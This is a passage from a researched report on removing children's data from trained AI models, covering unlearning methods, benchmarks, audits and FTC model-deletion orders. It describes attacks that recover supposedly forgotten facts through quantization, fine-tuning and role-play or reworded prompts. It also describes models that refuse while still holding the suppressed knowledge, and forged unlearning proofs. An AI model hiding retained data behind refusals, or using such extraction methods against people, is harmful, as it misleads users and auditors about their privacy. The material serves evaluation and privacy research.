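Unusual records are also harder to remove. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the oddly shaped digits had changed the model's weights the most. Removing the record of a child with a rare disorder would probably use up more of the allowance for errors than removing the record of a child with ear infections.

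Researchers have since extended certified removal to neural networks. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues review several such methods and find that many still rely on restrictive mathematical assumptions. A more recent method avoids some of these assumptions, but its accuracy can fall noticeably as the number of weights grows. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) write in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that nobody can measure the difference between the two distributions directly for large models. A company without a proof therefore has to rely on indirect tests.

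Differential privacy limits each record's influence from the start, so that there is less to remove later. A training algorithm is differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) ∈ S)

The developer usually achieves this by limiting how much a single example can change the weights and adding noise. If D₂ is D₁ without Hanna's record, the condition already limits how much the model can reveal about whether her record was in the training data. The company could therefore do nothing when she withdraws and still meet the standard for certified removal.

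Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning, because a record keeps some influence unless ε is 0, and at 0 a model cannot learn anything from its data. Guo and colleagues are less concerned, because there is little need to remove data that a model never memorised. This resembles the disagreement between the control-based and harm-based views of withdrawal. A very small ε may satisfy Hanna if she fears exposure, but not if she objects to taking part.

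A small ε can also make a model nearly useless. With ε at about 0.1, a fully private network in Guo and colleagues' experiments correctly identified only 22.7 percent of house-number digits. A private network topped with a linear model that allowed data removal correctly identified 71.2 percent.

### When one child contributes many records

Both inequalities apply to one record at a time, but a camera may have saved hundreds of clips of Hanna. If we remove her clips one by one, each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε. These factors multiply, so the limit for k clips is e^(kε).

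Suppose a classmate thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Hanna's clips were in the training data, and then studies the model. If ε is 0.1 per clip, the formula limits how sure he can become.

| Clips of Hanna | Largest factor | Highest the 50 percent can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 2.72 | 73 percent |
| 30 | 20.1 | 95 percent |
| 300 | About 10 trillion | Practically 100 percent |

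These are worst cases, and a real attacker might learn much less. But a company that advertises an ε of 0.1 per clip has guaranteed almost nothing to a child it filmed every night for a year. The meaningful figure is ε per child, calculated by comparing datasets with and without all of one child's clips. To keep that figure low, the company has to add more noise or use fewer clips of each child. A limit of ten clips per child seems a sensible start, since a three-hundredth night of footage from the same cot probably improves a sleep detector very little.

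Certified removal has a similar weakness. In Guo and colleagues' worst-case analysis, the limit on the error grows in proportion to the number of records if the developer removes them one at a time, and to the square of that number if it removes them together. A few children with many records each could use up an error allowance meant for thousands of single records.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose protecting the data before training. In one version, the developer shuffles details such as age and postcode among groups of at least k similar people, so that the chance of correctly matching a record to a person is at most 1 in k. The developer trains a model on this protected data, saves a copy, then fine-tunes the model on the real data. When Hanna withdraws, the developer returns to the saved copy and fine-tunes it again without her real record.

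The model still learns from the protected version of her record, so the removal isn't exact. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the law doesn't require more, because anonymised information is no longer personal data. They tested the method on four datasets of tables and images, which are more like a hospital's records than a teenager's chats.

### Models with removable parts

A developer can also keep some of the data's influence in a separate part of the model and remove that part later. Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its partner universities built FlexOlmo, a language model that works this way. It is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts to use for each token.

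In an ordinary mixture of experts, the developer trains all the experts together on all the data, so deleting one does not remove any particular person's data. For FlexOlmo, the researchers trained a model on public text. Each data owner then receives a copy and trains one new expert on its own data, while the public part stays frozen. Because every expert is trained with the same frozen part, the experts can work together, although no owner has access to another's data. An owner can withdraw by having its expert and the router's entry for it deleted.

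The researchers simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The complete model had 37 billion weights, of which it used 20 billion at a time. Across 31 tests, it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

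Keeping the data apart did have a drawback. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a conventional mixture of experts with access to all the data scored 51.5 using twice as much computation. With the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, the conventional model scored 46.3.

Deleting an expert removes its owner's data exactly, as long as nothing else in the model has learned from that data. After combining the experts, however, the developer can also choose to tune the whole router on public texts that resemble each owner's collection. The router's entries for the remaining experts may then carry a slight trace of the deleted expert, so for exact removal the developer should repeat the tuning without it.

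The owners in this design are institutions, not children. If a hospital contributed an expert and Hanna withdrew, deleting the expert would also remove every other patient's data. The hospital would do better to retrain its expert without her, using a twentieth as much text as the public model needed. A chatbot company could train one expert on the teenagers born in each year. The router could then learn which expert suits a question, which might avoid some of the bad votes that sharding by age produces. Nobody in this research has tried that, and the chats from a single birth year might be too few to train a good expert.

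While an owner's expert remains in the model, it can leak the owner's data. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents by giving the model the start of each one. They recovered 0.7 percent from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included, and 0.1 percent from a public model that was not trained on the mathematics collection. For sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy. Ai2 also released FlexOlmo for anyone to download, and deleting an expert from the official version does not delete it from other people's copies.

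Adapters are a lighter version of the same idea. A company trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the main model unchanged. Shi and colleagues mention earlier projects that used adapters to let people opt out. A company could train one adapter on all the data that children or their parents may later withdraw, or a separate one for each school. Deleting the adapter restores the main model exactly, provided the company never used the adapter's outputs to train anything else. However, a small adapter can't learn as much as a full model, so the company would gain less from the data.

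### Preparing a model for withdrawals

*Ready2Unlearn* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the data mixed together but trains the model so that data will be easier to remove later. The developer sorts its data into "revocable" data, which people may want removed, and "stable" data, such as encyclopedia articles. A chatbot company could label every minor's conversation revocable.

The later removal uses gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by shifting the weights to increase errors on the forget set. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates such a step on the revocable data and adjusts the weights so that the step would quickly raise errors on that data, do little damage to everything else, and be hard to undo by training on similar text.

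Duan and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and on four language models, the largest with about 3 billion weights. In the image tests, they removed one category at a time. When the prepared model's accuracy on that category had fallen to 50 percent, models trained in other ways were still at about 75 percent on average. The preparation added an average of 13.7 percent to training time.

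The result falls well short of the formal definition. In one measurement on handwritten digits, removal lowered accuracy on the unwanted digit from 97.8 to 56.7 percent and on the other digits from 98.6 to 75.6 percent. A model that had never trained on the unwanted digit would not recognise it at all and should be no worse at recognising the others. Continuing the removal would lower accuracy on the unwanted digit further, but the method does not ensure that the result matches a retrained model. Marino and colleagues warn that removal can also go too far, because an unnaturally large error on a record can reveal that the record was once in the training data.

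The preparation also becomes less effective as training continues. When Duan and colleagues applied it early and then continued with ordinary training, later removal was slower than when they applied it at the end, though still faster than with no preparation. This is a serious limitation for children's data, because a company that prepared its model when Hanna was fourteen might have trained it further many times before she turned eighteen. Ready2Unlearn is a way to improve approximate unlearning, and it shares the weaknesses of those methods.

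### Do leading developers use such designs?

These studies include no example of a leading AI company that trains its main chatbot in shards or with a removable expert for each data owner. Anthropic evidently does not remove individual users' chats this way, since the chats stay in its trained models after a user opts out.

Industry respondents told the British regulator that retraining was impractical, and they may be right about the models they have already built. The excuse is weaker for future models, because a company that knows which accounts belong to teenagers can decide before training to keep their chats in a separate part of the model.

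## Approximate unlearning and how well it survives testing

The chatbot company mixed Hanna's chats with everyone else's before training, so it has no shard or expert to delete, and it won't retrain a large model for one person. It can still use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model's weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on her chats. This is fast. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces one such method, reports times of 1 to 38 minutes for removing a tenth of a small dataset from models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will match a retrained one, so the company can only find out whether it does by testing.

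### Three ways to adjust the weights

Training lowers the model's error on a text x, which is

ℓ(θ, x) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p for the probability the model gives each token xₜ after the tokens before it. If the model completes "Hanna's rabbit is called" with "Biscuit" at a probability of 0.9, its error on that token is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, the error is about 6.9.

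Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set F:

θ ← θ + η ∇ℓ(θ, F)

Each step shifts the weights slightly to make "Biscuit" less probable. The error can grow without limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Because the same weights also produce ordinary English, the model stops writing sensibly about anything if the developer continues for too long.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. The developer minimises

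−ℓ(θ, F) + λ ℓ(θ, R)

where R is a sample of the data it wants to keep and λ sets how much that sample counts. Each step now pushes the weights away from Hanna's chats and pulls them back towards other people's text. Weights that matter mostly for her chats can move a long way, while those that everyone's text depends on stay close to where they were. In a variant that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, describe, the developer penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retained text.

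Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, limits the push itself. The developer minimises

(2/β) log(1 + (p(x) / p₀(x))^β)

where p₀(x) is the probability the original model gave the whole text, p(x) is the current probability, and β is a constant, often 0.1. This amounts to gradient ascent with a brake. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the push has its full strength. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each token in a 20-token answer from 0.9 to 0.1. With β at 0.1, the push is then down to about 2 percent of its initial strength, so the weights barely move any further. Developers usually combine NPO with a retain term as well.

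These methods make certain outputs less probable rather than finding Hanna's data in the weights and deleting it. Many different changes to the weights can lower those probabilities, and some leave most of the information in place.

### How researchers measure forgetting

The standard test for language models is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, so researchers can fine-tune another copy without the removed authors and use it as a reference. A score called forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles this reference on questions about the removed authors, with 1 as the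 best result. Another score, model utility, measures how well the unlearned model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general knowledge.

MUSE, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published the same year, tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria: whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it answers questions about their content, whether a membership test can detect that they were in the training data, whether the model keeps its general abilities, whether the method copes with large removals, and whether it copes with repeated ones. Repeated removals matter here because people turn eighteen at different times and could each ask for their data to be removed then. Most of the eight methods tested reduced verbatim and factual recall to some extent, but only one avoided severe leakage in the membership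 test, and the methods handled successive requests badly.

A model can score low on recall because it is broken. In *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, the journalist 王 (2026) describes a test in which researchers at Hefei University of Technology applied an existing unlearning method to a model that handles images and text. The model repeated a single word when asked which city a person lived in, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour of someone in a photo. It would have scored well on a measure that only counted leaked facts, so the team scored the coherence of answers separately.

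A model can also write fluently and decline to answer while still retaining the information. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of "Biscuit" from 0.9 to 0.002 and makes "I don't know" the most likely reply. Hanna would see only the refusal. But if every other rabbit name has a probability below 0.0001, someone who could read the probabilities could still identify the right one.

### Two early warnings

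Developers often quantize a finished model, which means rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This can bring back content that unlearning was meant to remove. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues quantized models that had gone through unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve usefulness, the models retained about 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten content before quantization and 83 percent after it.

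Quantizing a model, which means rounding its weights, can undo unlearning, probably because careful unlearning methods change the weights very little. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.237 to 0.241. If the rounded version allows only steps of 0.05, both values become 0.25 and the change disappears. This can happen without an attack, since a company might quantize a model just to save money.

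The other warning came from an experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and briefly trained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the remaining facts, which could not be inferred from the retrained ones. Accuracy on the remaining facts returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. The extra training could not have restored those facts if unlearning had removed them.

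Tian and Zhou note in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* that unlearning methods based on lowering probabilities are vulnerable to later fine-tuning, even on harmless data unrelated to the forgotten material. A chatbot company updates its models regularly, so it would have to repeat its tests on Hanna's chats after each update.

### The Microsoft and University of Massachusetts study

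Hughes (2026) announced a newer study for Microsoft on 30 November 2026 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. The next day, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, on all 200 TOFU authors and then removed two of them. They compared NPO with three other methods that change the model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the forgotten material.

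A separate language model then asked each unlearned model 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and multiple choice. When an attempt failed, it reworded the question and tried again. Another model rated how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery | Lowest style (multiple choice) | Highest style |
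|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Before any unlearning, the same attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time. The headline figure of 84.3 percent is the average for RMU, which also did worst on the standard test. SimNPO's result is more troubling. By forget quality, it was almost indistinguishable from a model never trained on the two authors, yet three quarters of the attacks on it succeeded.

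These percentages probably overstate how much survived. Gupta and colleagues report no recovery rate for a model never trained on the authors, and such a model would not score zero, because some facts are easy to guess. The study's main example is a model revealing that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The automatic rating also made mistakes. A reply from SimNPO's model that gave the same author's parents as an architect and a journalist scored 0.739, although the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. A human who checked ten replies agreed with the automatic rating on seven. Of the other three, two were wrong answers that counted as leaks and one was a real leak that scored just too low to count.

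Guessing cannot explain all the recovered facts, though. One model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award, and a second reproduced a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his style. The study is good evidence that facts can still be recovered from a model with high forget quality, but weaker evidence of how many remain.

Putting the 40 questions to the models in seven other languages, without any tricks, recovered much less. Only 2.95 percent of the replies were close enough to the true answer to count. The rate was highest in German, at 10 percent, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This test used a different measure of leakage, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

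Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and steer it through its prompt. These had forget-quality scores of 0.266 and 0.405 when there were two authors to forget, but both scored below 0.01 when there were twenty. If a company handled withdrawals this way, the method might work tolerably for the first few people and then hardly at all as more withdrew.

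Someone who wants to know a secret about Hanna usually already knows other things about her. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested a similar situation on the TOFU benchmark by mentioning two true facts about a forgotten author earlier in the conversation, then asking about something else. That single exchange fully undid the unlearning method SimNPO. A classmate who knows Hanna's school and her brother's name could have the same advantage without intending an attack.

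### Evidence from inside the models

Asking a model questions tests only its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at individual neurons, the small units inside a network that become active in response to particular patterns. They examined publicly available models from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge useful for hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

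新智元 reports that after unlearning, some models scored close to 25 percent on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test when they had to pick a letter from A to D, which is no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. On most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, 14 of 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability.

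They found that unlearning hid answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers internal activity that disrupts the rest of the calculation. For two methods that work this way, removing a single pattern of activity raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. In models treated with gradient ascent, NPO and some related methods, the answer seems to form about halfway through the calculation and then get suppressed near the end. In a few models, resetting several dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons returned some suppressed answers to first place.

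This evidence is stronger than the results from questioning, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answers changed with it. But it concerns a different kind of knowledge. A model learns about computer security from a vast number of texts, while it may have learned about Hanna's rabbit from five chats. A fact with so few sources might be easier to remove completely, but these experiments don't test that.

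### Why one child's data is hard to forget

Unlearning methods start from a list of examples to remove. This list is hard to draw up for a child because the same information usually appears in many places and in different words.

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes one example and leaves similar ones behind. They took a set of questions and answers, wrote 50 paraphrases of each one targeted for removal, and trained small language models on the whole collection. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the targets alone. In one model, seven of the eight methods left it answering the paraphrased questions better than before it was trained on the collection. The eighth damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer properly. The paraphrases also made the targets harder to remove.

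In one experiment with images, even full retraining did not prevent a deleted picture from being approximately reconstructed. Xu and colleagues trained a model on pictures that included a target and several variations of it, then retrained from scratch without the target. When the variations stayed in the training data, a technique that reconstructs training pictures from a model's weights still produced an image that closely resembled the target.

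They conclude that even retraining can fail to meet the definition of unlearning. That seems mistaken, because a model retrained without the forget set meets the usual definition by construction. The experiment shows that the forget set was too small. Either way, the company could remove exactly what Hanna asked it to remove, by the best method there is, and the model could still reveal the fact she was worried about.

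At fourteen, Hanna mentioned her leukaemia in many chats, sometimes as "my cancer", sometimes as "when I was ill", and once in a school essay she pasted in. The company can gather those mentions because they are all in her account. But her mother may have asked the same chatbot about the side effects of Hanna's treatment, and a friend may have asked what to say to a girl who had lost her hair. Those conversations are in other people's accounts, and together they could teach the model much of what her own chats taught it.

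To find the chats that mention Hanna, the company would have to search millions of private conversations, which is itself an intrusion. If it found her mother's chat, it would have to decide whether Hanna's withdrawal outweighs her mother's wish to leave that chat in. Removing only the sentences that identify Hanna would be a reasonable compromise. The camera company has an easier task because the hundreds of similar nights of footage are all in one account, so it can put every clip on the list.

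Marino and colleagues describe an "onion effect", in which unlearning some records can reveal information about others that remain. If Hanna was the most unusual patient in a hospital's data, removing her records could make the next most unusual patient easier to pick out. The hospital should therefore check whether unlearning has exposed any of the remaining children.

### The strongest positive results

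Xu and colleagues had more success when they widened the forget set. For pictures, they removed the target together with the images most like it. With five of these similar images removed, the reconstruction no longer resembled the target, and accuracy on one dataset was only 0.5 percent lower than after removing the target alone. For text, they generated new paraphrases of the target, unlearned them all, and added a little random noise to the model's internal values to spread the effect to other wordings. The models then answered the related questions about as badly as before learning the material.

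The researchers had put five similar pictures into the data, so they knew when they had found them all, but a company looking for mentions of Hanna would not know whether it had found every mention. A test with reworded questions also does not show how the models would respond to hostile prompting, quantization or later training.

According to 王, the Hefei team's method balanced forgetting and general ability well in two models that handle images and text. The team used 1,000 invented people with generated faces and made-up details such as jobs and salaries. They replaced the answers to be forgotten with refusals such as "I don't know", trained an adapter on them, and filtered out the changes that would damage what the model should keep. The treated model refused in fluent sentences and could still interpret medical images of eyes. It was also harder to get it to repeat the invented details.

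The method teaches the model to refuse, so its success doesn't show that the details have been removed from the weights. Zenglin Shi, who leads the team, acknowledges that a model may say "I don't know" only because it has learned to decline. For someone who fears that strangers will question the chatbot, a reliable refusal may be enough, at least while the company controls the model.

*BLADE* reports clean forgetting on TOFU with small models. Its membership-test scores were on the side that usually indicates too much forgetting, which can itself reveal that a record was removed. The researchers argue that this is harmless because the models still performed well on everything else. That argument is incomplete, because a model can do well on the other authors in the benchmark and still treat the forgotten ones differently from people it has never encountered.

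The robustness of unlearning also seems to depend on where in the model the developer makes changes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* finds stark differences in robustness when different components are trained. This fits what Shone and Dunlap found, since a change near the output can block an answer that earlier parts of the model still produce.

These results make it plausible that a company could remove a few well-defined facts from a small model so that ordinary users never see them again. They are much weaker evidence that a company could remove everything about a real child from a leading chatbot, because the experiments used invented people, prepared question sets and mostly small models.

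### What Hanna or an auditor could check

Hanna can test the chatbot by asking it about herself. If it tells her something that only she had typed, the removal has failed. If it doesn't, she has learned very little, because a filter, a refusal or a suppressed answer would look the same as removal. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the general point that users without privileged access cannot find out whether a company has removed their data.

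She would get further by asking for evidence. The company could tell her what it put in the forget set, which method it used and which later models it had built from the old weights. It could also share test results from before and after the removal, along with results for an invented girl of the same age. If the model reveals no more about Hanna than about the invented girl, that is some evidence that the removal worked.

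An auditor with access to the weights could compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, quantize a copy, train another copy on unrelated text, and repeat the questions after each change. Earlier models have revealed supposedly forgotten content under these conditions. Some verification methods involve planting distinctive artificial records before training, requesting their deletion, and looking for traces afterwards. This can catch a company that ignores deletion requests altogether, but it doesn't show what happened to a particular person's chats.

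*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) sets a much stricter standard. It compares the unlearned model with a "mirror model", which the developer retrains without the forget set. An opponent receives the original model, both datasets and the code, and has to identify which of the two models was unlearned. Unlearning succeeds only if no efficient opponent can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The opponent can see the weights in one version of the test, and only the outputs in the other.

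Brimhall and colleagues tried this on image classifiers with four unlearning methods, including one that comes with a mathematical certificate. They could tell the unlearned model from the mirror model in every case, using scores from membership tests and the difference between the models' predictions.

Their definition also has awkward consequences. A method without any randomness can pass only if it produces exactly the model that retraining would. Differential privacy can pass the output-based version only if the model becomes no better than an untrained one. Roughly, this is because if removing any one record must make practically no difference, a developer could remove them all one by one and still have practically the same model.

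The standard seems too strict for Hanna's case, because an opponent might recognise the unlearned model by a side effect of the procedure that contains nothing about her. But it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a company that passes today's tests may fail next year's. A regulator might sensibly treat a failed comparison as a reason to investigate, and evidence that someone can recover her data as a breach.

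Training records are not conclusive either. Brimhall and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dishonest developer forges a proof of unlearning. By carefully choosing and ordering batches of permitted data, the developer can produce the same weights as a model trained on the forbidden data, then present a record that shows only the permitted data. It is hard to imagine a company taking that much trouble over one teenager's chats, but an auditor who reads only training records could miss the forgery.

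Unlearning can create a new privacy risk, because an attacker who has both the old and the new weights can sometimes reconstruct the removed data by comparing them. If the company publishes its models, anyone may have kept the earlier version, and releasing a corrected one could draw attention to the data Hanna wanted removed.

### Audits as a game

Tests cost money, and companies have a reason to do as little unlearning as they can get away with. Lin and colleagues model this as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses ε, the limit on how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. An infinite ε means ignoring the request. The model's performance falls by

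G η² / ε

where η is the share of the training data that people have withdrawn and G is a constant that depends on the model. If twice as many people withdraw, the loss at the same ε is four times as large. To avoid losing more performance, the company would have to let ε grow fourfold, which means less thorough unlearning.

The auditor chooses how many tests to run, and a company that fails any of them pays a fine and has to repeat the unlearning properly. More tests catch more cheating, because a single test can miss it. If one test has a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation, ten independent tests have an 89 percent chance. But more tests also flag more compliant companies. If one test wrongly flags a compliant company 5 percent of the time, ten such tests will flag it 40 percent of the time. A regulator that treats every failure as a violation would need very reliable tests, or a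 second check before it imposes a fine.

One of the model's main findings is that an auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company responds with weaker unlearning, which is easier to detect. This holds only if companies react as the model predicts. The regulator would also find it hard to explain to young adults that it was checking less because more of them had withdrawn consent.

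Auditors do better when they announce how intensively they will inspect, because the company then adjusts its behaviour before the audit rather than after a fine. In the simulations, both the auditor and the company gained compared with secret audits.

The calculations assume that someone can prove a limit on ε, which is possible for simple models but not yet for a large chatbot. Even without such a proof, a regulator could publish a list of tests in advance, including hostile questions, quantization and further training, and require companies to show that a child's data still can't be recovered after each one.

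## Orders to delete models, and claims for payment

If a company cannot remove Hanna's chats from a model, it can still delete the model. In the United States, the FTC has ordered several companies to destroy models after accusing them of obtaining people's data unlawfully. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up both the data and what it built with it.

### Everalbum and Kurbo

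Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on, but switched it on itself for everyone outside three American states and the European Union. It also allegedly kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying this. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it had to delete:

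- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, the "face embeddings" (lists of numbers that describe a face) of users who had not expressly consented to them
- within 90 days, any "affected work product", meaning models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users, which includes their photos

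The clause on models is stricter than the one on face embeddings. Everalbum could keep a user's embedding if she had consented, but the definition of affected work product has no exception for consent. Read literally, the definition covers even a model trained only on photos of people who had agreed.

Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) wrote that this seemed to be the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete intellectual property built with unlawfully obtained data. In an earlier case over children's data, Google paid $170 million but kept its algorithms, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the change "an important course correction" in a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*.

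The FTC first used the remedy for children's data a year later, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight management app to children as young as eight. The government accused them of collecting children's health information without the parental notice and consent that COPPA requires. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department, and a court approved the settlement in March 2022.

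The companies had to delete the data from every account for which they had not notified a parent and obtained consent (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). From then on, they could keep a child's data for at most a year after the child last used the app. They also had 90 days to destroy any models built "in whole or in part" using personal information collected from children through Kurbo (quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*, 2022).

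Parents could therefore prevent the deletion of their child's data by consenting late, but the quoted definition contains no such exception for models. In its announcement, the FTC described the clause more narrowly, as covering work product that used illegally collected data. The 2023 order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC*, which concerned an education platform, put that limit into the definition. Edmodo had to destroy only models built with data it had collected from children without a parent's consent or a school's authorisation.

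Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these companies destroyed. Everalbum and WW each had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement. The FTC could also inspect Everalbum's records, interview its staff and pose as a customer. But Everalbum's order did not require a technical test or a public report, and neither company's deletion clause names a particular model. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reported that Everalbum had already closed the Ever app and was still selling face recognition under the name Paravision. A company can lose its models and stay in business if it can train new ones on other data.

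### The Alexa recordings

The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon is closer to Hanna's. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, records what people, including children, say to it. The FTC alleged that Amazon stored children's recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes failed to delete them when parents asked. The charges did not concern whether Amazon had been allowed to make the recordings. Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty, also without admitting or denying the allegations.

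The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required Amazon to identify child profiles that nobody had used for at least 18 months and delete the children's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asked Amazon to keep it. Amazon also had to delete any information that parents had asked it to delete, and could not use that information afterward to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models.

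In the FTC's announcement of the case, the agency official Samuel Levine said that companies may not keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The order, however, expressly allows Amazon to go on using any data product it created before it deleted the information. Amazon could therefore erase a nine-year-old's recordings, which it should have deleted earlier, and still use a speech model trained on them.

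The Alexa order is therefore a poor precedent for Hanna. If Amazon could keep its models after allegedly ignoring parents' requests, an American regulator is unlikely to demand more from a company that deletes her files promptly. Amazon may have received lenient treatment because most of Alexa's recordings presumably came from adults, and millions of households used the service. But Everalbum's order also covered models that only partly depended on users' photos.

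### Could the remedy apply after a valid consent?

All four companies faced allegations that they had broken the law. If Hanna's parents gave valid consent and she withdraws it at eighteen, the earlier training remains lawful, so the main reason for destroying the model does not apply.

Chopra wanted Everalbum to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" as a deterrent, because a company that pays a fine and keeps its model may still profit. But there is nothing to deter if a company asked the parents honestly and stopped using the data when their daughter objected. If it risked losing its model every time someone withdrew consent, it would have a reason to avoid relying on consent at all, and in Europe it could try to rely on legitimate interests instead.

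Deterrence is still a good reason to order the deletion of any model the company trains on Hanna's clips after she withdraws, because that model has the same defect as Everalbum's. The FTC could also argue that the company deceived parents if it told them they could take back their child's data at any time, then kept a model that can reproduce Hanna's clips. Both charges against Everalbum concerned misleading statements to users, as the FTC explained in a letter about the settlement. A deception charge seems the most likely way for a withdrawal to lead to an American deletion order. A company can avoid such a charge by telling parents plainly that deletion does not change trained models.

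Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should be proportionate to the harm and to how seriously the company broke the rules, with targeted unlearning in some cases and destruction of the whole model in others. By that standard, destroying a model because one person has withdrawn valid consent is excessive if nobody can recover her data from it. Destruction would be easier to justify if 4,000 of the 10,000 children whose clips trained a sleep detector had withdrawn, because even though the company had done nothing unlawful, much of its product would come from people who no longer wanted to be part of it.

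Other people's interests also count. If a court ordered the Texas hospital to delete its forecasting model, doctors might miss illnesses that the model would have flagged, and other families' contributions would be lost. But this argument most protects the companies with the most users, so it can't be decisive. A court could let a developer run the old model until a replacement is ready. Everalbum had 90 days, and a hospital might reasonably need a year.

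Deleting a model seems justified if the company never had valid consent, if it used the data after a parent withdrew consent, or if outsiders can recover a child's data from the model and the company has no other way to prevent this. In other cases, withdrawing valid consent should not be enough to require deletion. Much therefore depends on whether the consent was valid, which is in dispute in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

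### *Doe v. OpenAI*

On 13 October 2026, a mother from Hawaii, suing as Jane Doe, filed a proposed nationwide class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes her complaint in detail. The claims below are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when that account appeared.

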